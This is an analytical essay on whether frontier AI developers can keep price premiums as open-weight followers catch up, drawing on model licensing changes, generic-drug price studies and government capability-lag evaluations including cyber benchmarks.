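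Open-weight models restrain prices only while somebody is willing to pay to develop new ones and give them away. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the accusations of distillation are true, closed developers are covering part of the research bill. Chinese industrial policy probably pays another part, though Artzi stresses how hard it is to tell. Lambert thinks open developers may eventually lack the revenue to keep chasing the frontier, and will turn to small, cheap models for particular jobs.

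Several developers have already become less generous, though not in a straight line.

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. Its policy since then is less clear. In August Alderson called Muse Spark 1.2 an open model, but he also mentioned strong hints that Meta would release its frontier weights, which suggests it hadn't yet done so. By late October Meta had a newer model, Muse Wonder. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to become the world's best open-weight model once Moonshot released its weights.

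Alibaba has changed course more than once on whether to publish the weights of its flagship Max models. It kept them closed until August 2026, when it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Under the licence, companies with revenue above $50 million could not freely use the weights to run a competing hosting or coding-assistant business, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). Three months later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights. In December it published a small Qwen4 model for local use, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes.

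Moonshot still releases the weights of its best models. It released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, about two weeks after it began selling access, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But it had tightened its licence terms earlier in the year. For Kimi K2, in 2025, it asked only that very large businesses display the model's name, while for K3 it added the separate agreement for larger hosts. The blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The K3 licence exempts companies that run the model only for internal use, so they can still avoid paying Moonshot.

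This is also happening outside China. Willison notes that the French company Mistral barred companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using its larger Devstral 2 coding model under the public licence, but released the small version freely.

DeepSeek is the main exception. Independent hosts sell DeepSeek's V4 Flash for less than DeepSeek does. Moonshot's and Alibaba's terms can prevent this kind of competition.

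Xu and colleagues offer a reason why developers move back and forth between open and restricted access. In their model, a developer that expects to lose its customers shares everything and charges a high fee while it can. Once customers are worth keeping, it restricts access so that rivals benefit less. If customers become strongly attached, it can lower its fee and open up again. On this account, tighter licences may be temporary for some developers.

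Tighter licences also give frontier prices only limited support. If Moonshot's terms add $2 to what hosts charge per million tokens, the ceiling on frontier prices rises by only about $2. Even a fully closed follower can be cheap. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, about a fifth and a ninth of Fable 5.2's prices. But no other host can sell it for less than Alibaba does, and a buyer who won't send data to Alibaba can't use an American host instead.

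The premium would last only if followers fell further behind or stopped. American open models could help prevent that, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to support them, because it doesn't want to depend on a few giant customers that could design their own chips. But Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models.

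### Where the two views part

Both views rely on the same price ceiling, which rises with the gap in success rates and the cost of a failure. An example shows how the same ceiling can support different conclusions.

Suppose that a failure costs the buyer $100 in 100 of 1,000 tasks and $4 in the other 900. The trailing model costs buyers $0.50 a task and succeeds 80% of the time. The frontier model succeeds 95% of the time and costs its developer $1 a task to run. If the developer charges everyone $1.10, the most that buyers with cheap failures will pay, it earns $100 above running costs. If it charges $15.50 and sells only to buyers with expensive failures, it gives up 90% of the market but earns $1,450.

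Suppose the trailing model improves to 90%. The price ceiling for tasks where failure is expensive drops to $5.50, and the developer's surplus falls to $450. The developer still charges 11 times the trailing price, as Lambert would expect, but it has lost more than two thirds of the money that pays for research. A new frontier model that succeeded 99% of the time would raise the surplus only to $850. To recover fully, the developer would need harder tasks at which the trailing model still often fails, and Lambert expects smarter models to open up such markets.

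The disagreement therefore comes down to three points that evidence can test:

- How many buyers face costly failures, and how much they spend. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that the newest model adds little to most work. Lambert thinks that demand for the best agents will spread across knowledge work. Spending matters more here than the number of customers or tokens.
- How long the lag lasts. On an Interconnects podcast, Lambert put Chinese open models four to six months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index, against 53 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The premium could survive such scores if followers remain much less reliable on long or unusual tasks.
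- Whether open releases continue near the frontier. Small free models won't restrain flagship prices much if the large ones stay closed. The test is whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or somebody else keeps publishing models that buyers would accept in place of a flagship, on terms that let independent hosts compete.

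## What generic entry did to drug prices, and how far the comparison holds

Drug markets show how buyers respond to a cheap substitute, including those who don't switch. Economists have tracked American drug prices through hundreds of generic launches since the Hatch-Waxman Act. They measure the generic's price separately from the brand-name drug's, a distinction the AI debate tends to miss. The generic usually sells for much less than the brand-name drug did before, but the brand-name drug's own price often doesn't fall at all.

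### How far generic prices fall

In *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, a study for the FDA, Conrad and Lutter (2019) examined 181 drug products that first faced generics between 2015 and 2017. For each product and month, they divided the average generic price by the brand's price in the three months before generics arrived. They then took the median of these ratios for each number of generic producers. They did this with both manufacturer prices, which drug makers receive, and invoice prices, which pharmacies pay. Invoice prices include the wholesaler's markup, which Conrad and Lutter take to be about 19% on generics and 1% on brands.

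The US health department's policy research office, ASPE, found much smaller falls. Its *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025) uses 2007–2022 records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to follow 446 drugs for three years after their first generic entered the market. Prices fell by about 20% with around three competitors and by 70–80% with ten or more.

| Generic sellers | Fall in manufacturer prices | Fall in invoice prices | Fall in Medicare prices |
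| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% | 31% | 15% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% | 18% |
| 3 | 68% | 55% | 28% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% | 33% |
| 6 | 94% | 90% | 46% |
| 10 or more | 99% | 98% | 69% |

The Medicare column covers drugs that first faced generics in 2016–2019. Its figures start from a 15% discount with one seller, the low end of ASPE's 15% to 25% range, and add ASPE's estimate of the effect of further sellers. ASPE's rounded figure of 20% for three competitors is a better match for its earliest group of drugs, for which the same calculation gives 21%. Conrad and Lutter's rounded figure is a fall of more than 95% with six or more producers, but that combines products with exactly six producers and those with many more.

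The studies' estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Conrad and Lutter compare different drugs, some with one generic producer and some with ten. A drug that attracts ten producers probably has a big market and may be easy to make, so its generics might be cheap even with fewer producers. ASPE's regression compares each drug with itself as the number of sellers changes. This removes lasting differences between drugs, so it is a better guide to how one more competitor affects prices.

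The two studies also use different prices. Medicare's are what insurance plans pay pharmacies, so they include the pharmacy's margin as well as the wholesaler's, and pharmacies tend to earn more on generics than on brands. ASPE also counts companies that only repackage or relabel a drug, so ten sellers in its data may be fewer than ten independent makers. Neither study shows how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

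Both studies probably overstate the discount, because they leave out the rebates that brand companies pay to insurers. ASPE cites an official estimate that these rebates averaged 17.5% in Medicare's drug plans in 2014. A brand drug priced at $100 would cost $82.50 after that rebate, so a generic at $61 would be 26% cheaper instead of 39%. Comparisons of AI list prices have the same weakness, because they leave out any negotiated discounts.

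The first generic used to make less difference. FDA's *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2006), based on sales from 1999 to 2004, found that a lone generic cost only slightly less than the brand, while a second brought the average generic price down to nearly half the brand's. The older study covered every product with enough brand and generic sales, including long-established ones in small markets. Conrad and Lutter counted only recent launches and warn that including older products might give different results. The choice of baseline doesn't explain the smaller first-generic discount in the older study. That study compared generics with the brand's current price, which would make the discount look bigger if brands raise their prices after generic entry.

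A lone generic seller has little reason to price much below the brand. Aitken, Berndt and colleagues (2018), in *The Regulation of Prescription Drug Competition and Market Responses*, describe how Apotex launched a copy of the blood thinner Plavix in August 2006, while the patent was still in dispute. For three weeks Apotex sold the only generic, at about 87% of the brand's price. Then a court stopped it, and lasting generic competition did not begin until 2012.

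The 180 days of exclusivity that the Hatch-Waxman Act gives some generic companies have a similar effect. *Entry Threats and Pricing in the Generic Drug Industry* (Wendling and Tenn, 2010) compared 312 drugs that first faced generics between 2003 and 2008. Generics with exclusivity were about 30% more expensive than the others for six months, and the difference had almost disappeared by the eighth month.

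### Where generic companies enter and leave

Drugs with higher sales attract more generic makers. *Generic Competition in the US Pharmaceutical Industry* (Saha, Grabowski and colleagues, 2006) followed 40 drugs that first faced generics between 1992 and 1998. Drugs with at least 20 generic makers after a year had averaged $673 million in annual sales before generics arrived, and their generics cost an average of 20% of the brand price. Drugs with one or two generic makers had averaged $101 million, and their generics cost an average of 65% of the brand price.

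The number of competitors a drug attracts depends on more than the size of its market. Among the six drugs that Aitken and colleagues studied, the cholesterol drug Lipitor had by far the most prescriptions but only seven competitors after a year. The blood-pressure drug Cozaar had less than a quarter as many prescriptions but 14 competitors. Augmentin XR, an antibiotic with a tiny market and a complicated manufacturing process, had two.

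Large markets probably attract trailing AI developers, as they do generic companies. A follower will want to train its model for whatever earns frontier developers the most, so coding is an obvious target. But an AI developer chooses its markets less precisely than a generic company does, because one general model competes in many markets at once.

Wendling and Tenn also tested whether the threat of entry alone lowers prices, which is the idea behind contestable markets. They compared the first generic seller's price before and after its exclusivity ended, adjusting for the number of rivals that entered, and used drugs without exclusivity as a control group. In small markets, the first seller cut its price once rivals were free to enter, and few of them entered, while in large markets it kept its price high until rivals entered.

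The seller in that test was a generic company, so the evidence on brand pricing is indirect. Still, it suggests that a frontier developer in a lucrative market wouldn't cut prices just because it expected a cheap rival. This is less of a problem for Alderson's version of the argument, because the open-weight models he has in mind are already on sale.

Sellers also leave generic markets. *Report Highlights Cracks in the Market for Generic Competition* (Mezher, 2017) summarises research by Berndt, Conti and Murphy on the American market from 2004 to 2016. After 2007 the median number of makers per generic fell to two, from between two and three, and 40% of generics had a single maker. Generic prices rose as entry slowed and the number of competitors fell.

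The report doesn't estimate how much prices rise when one maker leaves. ASPE's figures allow a rough guess, if prices rise when sellers leave by as much as they fall when sellers enter. For drugs first copied in 2016–2019, going from ten or more sellers to five would then nearly double the generic price, from 31% of the old brand price to 59%. That assumption is very uncertain, because the estimates come from the first three years after generic entry, when sellers are mostly entering the market.

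This finding only partly carries over. When a host stops offering an open-weight model, another company with the chips to run it can download the same files and take the host's place. A developer that stops releasing weights is much harder to replace.

### Why the brand's price can rise

Early studies of the Hatch-Waxman era found little sign that generic entry pushed brand prices down. In *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals*, Frank and Salkever (1997) studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the early to mid-1980s. Generic prices fell a lot, but brand prices rose. Grabowski and Vernon's *Brand Loyalty, Entry, and Price Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (1992) used data on 18 drugs, mostly from 1984 to 1988. According to Saha and colleagues, the trend in the brand's price was much the same before and after entry for most of these drugs. The economist Frederic Scherer called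 this pattern the generic competition paradox, and the name stuck.

Frank and Salkever had already proposed market segmentation as an explanation in 1992. Before generics arrive, a brand company has to set one price for everybody, and it can't raise that price too far without losing price-sensitive buyers. Once those buyers switch to the generic, only loyal buyers remain, and the company may earn more by charging them a higher price.

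A hypothetical drug has 1,000 patients, of whom 800 will pay up to $100 and the other 200 will pay up to $120. The drug costs almost nothing to make. Several generics then enter the market at $15.

| | Brand price | Brand's patients | Brand revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before generics | $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| After: the brand matches the generics and keeps everyone | $15 | 1,000 | $15,000 |
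| After: the brand sells only to loyal patients | $120 | 200 | $24,000 |

The company raises its price by 20% and loses 76% of its revenue. This is still its best option, because matching the generics' price would bring in even less. The average patient pays $36, down from $100. If the generics cost more than $24, the company would do better to match their price and keep everyone, so the paradox depends on a steep fall in generic prices as well as on loyalty.

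Later evidence is more mixed. Saha and colleagues found that each additional generic maker was associated with a fall of about 0.2% in the brand's price, after adjusting for drug-price inflation. A year after entry, the average brand price had dropped only for drugs with more than 16 generic makers.

In *The ‘Generic Competition Paradox’ Revisited*, Saha and Xu (2021) go further and argue that the paradox no longer exists. They tracked 78 drugs from 2009 to 2020. Brand list prices, again adjusted for drug-price inflation, rose by 6.0% a year before generic entry and fell by 1.3% a year afterwards. They think brands have become more cautious because the firms that manage drug benefits for insurers and employers now push generics so hard. The three largest of these firms handled 90% of purchasing in 2017.

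The 1.3% fall comes from a regression that estimates separate effects for market size, authorised generics and the number of generic makers, so strictly it applies to a drug for which all of these are zero. In Saha and Xu's simpler regression, which leaves them out, brand prices kept rising after entry by about 2% a year, compared with nearly 7% before. The evidence is convincing that brand price growth slowed after entry, but weaker that prices fell. List prices also exclude rebates, so nobody outside the companies can see what buyers paid.

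For AI, this means that a steady or rising flagship price doesn't show that a frontier developer is safe from cheap followers. The developer might have a growing base of loyal customers, or it might be charging more to a shrinking one. Only its revenue and margins can show which is happening.

### How much volume brands lose

Brands used to keep more of their sales after generics arrived. *Recent trends in brand-name and generic drug competition* (2013) found that among new drugs that first faced generics in 1999–2000, the brand still had 44% of units after a year. For drugs that first faced generics in 2011–2012, it had 16%, or 11% if annual sales had been at least $250 million. If total use stays the same, a brand left with 16% of its old volume would need to charge about six times as much to earn the same revenue. No study here found a price rise close to that.

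Aitken and colleagues used pharmacy data to study six widely prescribed drugs that lost exclusivity between 2009 and 2013. In the first six months, patients left the brand much faster than the drug's average price fell, while the brands kept raising their prices. A brand company can therefore lose most of its sales before generic competition has fully developed.

### The originator's own cheap version

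A brand company can respond with an authorised generic, a cheap version of its own drug without the brand name, which it sells through a subsidiary or licenses to a generic company. The 180-day exclusivity blocks other generic applicants but not authorised generics. Brand companies launched one for 45 of the 78 drugs in Saha and Xu's sample.

The example above shows why a brand-name company might launch an authorised generic. Suppose that during the 180 days a single generic sells at $60, and that price-sensitive patients divide evenly between sellers that charge the same. If the company cuts the brand's price to $60, it gets 400 of those patients plus the 200 loyal ones, which brings in $36,000. If it keeps the brand at $120 and launches an authorised generic at $60, each brings in $24,000, for a total of $48,000 (less whatever a licensee takes). Once the generic price falls to $15, the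 authorised generic would bring in at most $6,000.

In two of the cases that Aitken and colleagues studied, the brand and its licensee together kept almost two thirds of the volume during the exclusivity period, and in the others they kept less than half. Some authorised generics cost more than the independent generic, and others cost much less. Saha and Xu found that brands with an authorised generic raised their list prices roughly 2.8 percentage points a year faster after entry than brands without one. We would expect this from segmentation, since the company already has another product for price-sensitive buyers.

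Frontier developers use a similar strategy when they sell small, cheap models alongside a flagship. The strategy may work better for them than for drug companies. An authorised generic is the same medicine as the brand, so the drug company relies on loyalty to keep some customers paying the higher price. A small model is worse at hard tasks, so customers who need those tasks done have a reason to buy the flagship. The drug companies' market shares can't be applied to AI developers, because those shares come from a period when the law allowed almost no other competition.

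### An identical molecule against an imperfect substitute

A patient who switches to a generic gets the same active ingredient, whereas a company that switches to a trailing model gets a different product, which it has to test first and which may fail on different tasks. ASPE's regression gives some indication of how much this matters. Each further seller of the same molecule lowered the generic price by an average of six or seven percentage points of the old brand price. Each additional molecule in the same broad group of drugs changed the generic price by half a point or less, and in the latest period raised it.

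This suggests that a similar product puts much less pressure on prices than a copy does. The evidence is weak, though, because the groups are broad enough to put all antidepressants together and ASPE included the variable as a control.

Some buyers are wary even of an exact copy. Patients on the antipsychotic Clozaril needed weekly blood tests because the drug put them at risk of life-threatening infections. Its only generic sold for two thirds of the brand's price and had 10% of the volume after a year, compared with an average of 55% across the 40 drugs Saha and colleagues studied. They found that restricted drugs like Clozaril lost less of their volume to generics, even after adjusting for the number of makers.

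These patients resemble AI buyers for whom a failure is expensive, but AI buyers have another reason to stay because the frontier model is usually better. So frontier developers should keep more than the 16% of customers that brand drugs keep. This argument is weaker if the trailing model is almost as good.

### Who makes the switch

Drug buyers rarely choose the generic for themselves. Laws in many states let pharmacists substitute it automatically unless the doctor forbids it, and insurers charge patients less for generics. *Recent trends in brand-name and generic drug competition* attributes much of the growth in generic use to such measures. Generics had the same molecule as the brand in both 1999 and 2012, so better copies can't explain the fall in the brand's share from 44% to 16%. More generic makers and lower prices may also have contributed.

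Before 1984, generics had a much smaller share of the market. Saha and colleagues cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that generics averaged 12.7% of the market for 29 leading brand drugs, excluding antibiotics. Cheap models on OpenRouter are in a similar position today, since closed models still get most of the usage.

The speed at which brand-name drugs now lose volume therefore doesn't carry over to AI. OpenRouter can act like a pharmacist by sending a request to the cheapest host of a particular model, but the customer normally decides whether to switch to a different model. Volume might move as quickly as it now does in drug markets if companies adopt software that sends every request to the cheapest adequate model, or if a few big buyers negotiate for everyone else.

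Another difference has the opposite effect. A business that buys tokens has a stronger reason to look for savings than an insured patient does, because the business pays the full bill, while the patient pays only part of the cost of a brand drug and may not care much about the rest.

### A long exclusivity period against a moving lag

New drugs that first faced generics in 2011–2012 had been on the market for an average of 12.9 years. The exact date of entry isn't always predictable, because generic companies challenge patents. They had challenged patents on 9% of the drugs that first faced generics in 1995, compared with 81% in 2012. Even so, a brand company usually has years to prepare. Saha and Xu found that brands raised prices faster than usual in the last six months before entry.

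A frontier developer can't time a last price rise like that, because it doesn't know when a rival will catch up. It also has far less time to earn its money back. If a drug earns its full revenue for 13 years and then 16% of that amount per year for two more, the last two years bring in about 2% of the total. If a model earns its full revenue for six months and then 16% of that rate for a year, the last year brings in 24%.

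The drug studies provide little evidence on whether a business can survive on such a short window. Brand companies make nearly all their sales of a drug before generics arrive, so they can afford to lose most of the market afterwards. A frontier developer depends much more on the price it can still charge after followers catch up.

### A fixed product against constant replacement

A drug company can't improve an old molecule, but it can launch a new version, such as an extended-release tablet. Aitken and colleagues classed three of their six drugs as new formulations of older ones. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, replaces its best model at least once a year, and customers can often move to the new one without changing supplier.

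The nearest equivalent is the drug industry as a whole. Mezher reports that generics account for nearly 90% of American prescriptions but only a quarter of spending on prescription drugs. Most of the money goes to brand-name drugs, including new ones that generic companies can't yet copy. Frontier developers might similarly lose most of the volume but keep most of the revenue, as Lambert expects.

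However, this part of the comparison depends heavily on legal protection, which keeps copies of a new drug off the market for over a decade. The history of drug prices supports the idea that new products can sustain a premium, but it can't show that they would if followers caught up within months.

A brand drug is also the same product before and after generic entry, so its price is easy to interpret. Flagship AI models keep improving, so the closest equivalent of the drug studies would track the price of a fixed level of capability.

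### Many hosts against a single seller

The comparison fits open-weight hosting best, because hosts of the same release sell the same model, just as generic companies sell the same molecule. The drug evidence suggests that a single host would charge nearly as much as the developer and that several would push the price towards running costs.

The percentages in the drug studies still don't transfer to AI, because they depend on how far the original price was above the cost of production. Saha and colleagues cite research which found that around eight approved generics were enough to bring prices down to long-run marginal cost, which for a pill can be a tiny fraction of the brand price. One year after generics arrived, the average generic of the heart drug Capoten cost 5% as much as the brand.

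Relative to their price, AI models cost much more to run than drugs cost to make. Anthropic's reported gross margin in 2025 was 40%, so on average a host that ran the same models at the same cost could undercut Anthropic by no more than 40% without losing money. Even with 19 hosts offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, the lowest output price was only 37% below Moonshot's. In Conrad and Lutter's data, drug prices fell by 98% or 99% when there were ten or more producers.

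The price of a given AI capability can fall by much more than 40%, but most of that fall has to come from smaller models, better software and cheaper chips. Generic competition, by contrast, lowers drug prices mainly by removing the seller's profit margin.

Closed followers fit the drug pattern badly. Alibaba is the only seller of Qwen4-Max, as Apotex briefly was of generic Plavix, and a lone generic seller should charge a little less than the brand. Yet Alibaba charges only a small fraction of Fable 5.2's price. Qwen4-Max competes with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models and with frontier models, and it is probably not good enough to sell for 87% of Anthropic's price. Counting the hosts of a single model therefore understates the competition, which also depends on how many other trailing models can do the same job.

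## How closely trailing models substitute for frontier models

Token prices are easy to compare, but differences in capability are harder to measure. Evaluators usually express how far the cheaper model trails as a lag in months. Estimates for 2026 range from about a month and a half to eight months, and evaluators often disagree about the same model.

### How CAISI measures the lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, adapts a method from exam statistics called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. CAISI (2026) applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, in four steps:

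1. Run the models on a shared set of benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks), control the agent software and token budgets, and mark each task right or wrong. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.
2. Assume that each model has one ability, θ, and each task one difficulty, δ, and that the chance of success is a logistic function of the difference: 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.
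3. Find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Five domains count equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
4. Find the American model with about the same ability, and count the months between the two releases.

On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 1,260, so its odds on any given task should be about 14 times better. How much that matters depends on how hard the task is:

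| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's implied chance |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |

On easy tasks a trailing model can be a close substitute even if its lag is long. (A buyer with expensive failures might still object to the second row, where V4 Pro fails more than ten times as often.)

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which was eight months older. But a single ability score hides differences between tasks, which is the method's main weakness. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% on both of CAISI's software benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bug reports from well-known software projects, but only 44% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting command-line tools in another programming language. On these scores, V4 Pro is a much closer substitute for GPT-5.5 for fixing bugs than for rewriting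 programs.

### Later tests of Chinese models

Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its cyber abilities were closer to the frontier, about equal to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table compares CAISI's scores for the two Chinese models with the better of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on each benchmark.

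| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Better US model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PortBench | Rewrite a tool in another language | 42% | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking challenges | 39% | 32% | 71% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser flaw into an attack | 21% | not tested | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs | 75% | 74% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91% | 90% | 96% |
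| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition maths | 99% | 97% | 100% |

CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers might get less help from those models with the hacking tasks than CAISI did. The comparison also leaves out Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched a week before GLM-5.2.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was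 almost seven months older.

V4 Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when new. Its lag on long attacks must therefore be more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

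Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with frontier models in July, but it is unclear by how much. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its overall cyber score on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported 21% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap is clearer for the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

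On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). It is the top open-weight model in Epoch AI's October estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). The estimated lag of 6-7 months is at the long end of AISI's summer range, so there is no sign that the cyber gap kept shrinking after GLM-5.2.

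### Two months or eight?

Evaluators who use different benchmarks get very different lags for the same model.

| Model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months (DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks) | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (Artificial Analysis index) | 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 months (Artificial Analysis index) | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Epoch Capabilities Index) |

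DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so the disagreement comes from the choice of tests rather than false scores. V4 Pro does worse on tests that DeepSeek left out of its report, including PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, which makes its choice more credible than a developer's. Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then three weeks old, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

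CAISI's eight-month figure isn't right for every buyer either. Cyber tasks and abstract puzzles make up two fifths of CAISI's score and software engineering only one fifth, which doesn't match how companies divide their AI spending. Outsiders can't check the PortBench scores because CAISI hasn't published the test, which is its own. CAISI is also part of a government that sees China as its main AI rival, although its detailed scores often make the Chinese models look good.

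The other two shorter estimates use an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on that index. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both Kimi K3 figures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the longer one. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, much as CAISI does with individual tasks.

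The ECI figure is imprecise because scaling01 had only preliminary results for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2 points. Epoch AI's scores put GPT-5.2, which was seven months old when K3 came out, at the bottom of that range and GPT-5.5, which was three months old, at the top. The uncertainty in K3's score alone therefore spans most of the range of estimates of its lag.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reached a similar range by judgement. His *On Kimi K3* puts the model at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six. Moonshot ran all of K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, which usually takes many more tokens than rivals use in similar tests, and Mowshowitz thinks the model does better on benchmarks than in practice. He also thinks its later training is closer to the frontier than its pretraining, partly because of distillation.

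### Is the gap closing?

The strongest claim that open models are catching up faster comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. For reasoning models, it took 8.5 months. For agents, it took 4.8 months counting from Opus 4.5, or six counting from GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

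It is plausible that the lag has shrunk, but three eras are weak evidence that it has halved, and the GPT-5.2 figure is a fall of less than a third. Epoch AI, which uses one index throughout, found that the lag grew slightly. It measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

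Some of this movement comes from the timing of releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of the first closed model to score at least as high on another Artificial Analysis index and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed and the model hadn't changed. Several flagship open releases since 2024 started roughly two to six months behind, with no obvious trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

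All these figures measure the lag backwards, from a new follower to the older frontier model it matches. A frontier developer planning its prices needs the forward-looking lag, the time until somebody matches the model it is releasing today. In July, scaling01 extended the trend lines and predicted that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its release, with a range of about nine to 14 months. That is roughly double the backward-looking lag, because Mythos Preview was far ahead of any model Chinese developers had.

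Raschka's data allow a check on a model that customers could buy. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 had in June, so on that index Fable 5's lead over open-weight models lasted at most 148 days. Fable 5.1 came out in September, and an open-weight model roughly matched its score 64 days later. CAISI's results give good reason to doubt that the index reflects what buyers care about. If it did, Fable 5.1 could have commanded a premium for only about two months, and Goldstein and Salib's reward for innovation would start to look too small.

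Release dates also understate frontier developers' technical lead, because these developers generally test their models for longer than their Chinese rivals do. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the launch of Fable 5. The commercial lead, measured by release dates, is shorter than the technical lead, but it is the one that matters for prices.

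### Why token prices mislead

V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, show how little a token price reveals. These were the prices per million tokens when CAISI compared them:

| | New input | Input the model has recently read | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Whether V4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper depends on the job, even if both use the same number of tokens. Summarising a long file, with 100,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, costs 21 cents with V4 Pro and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A coding agent that rereads a million tokens of its own earlier work, reads 50,000 new ones and writes 50,000 costs 28 cents with V4 Pro and 34 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

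Models also differ in how many tokens they use. Kimi K3 came third on an extended version of the *New York Times* Connections word puzzles, but Mowshowitz notes that it cost more to run on them than Fable 5 did. K3's list prices were 30% of Fable 5's for both input and output, so unless discounts explain the difference, K3 must have used more than three times as many tokens.

Cost per solved task is the better measure. It multiplies the tokens a model uses by their prices and counts only the tasks the model gets right. On this measure, V4 Pro's advantage over GPT-5.4 mini is much smaller than most talk of cheap Chinese AI implies. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

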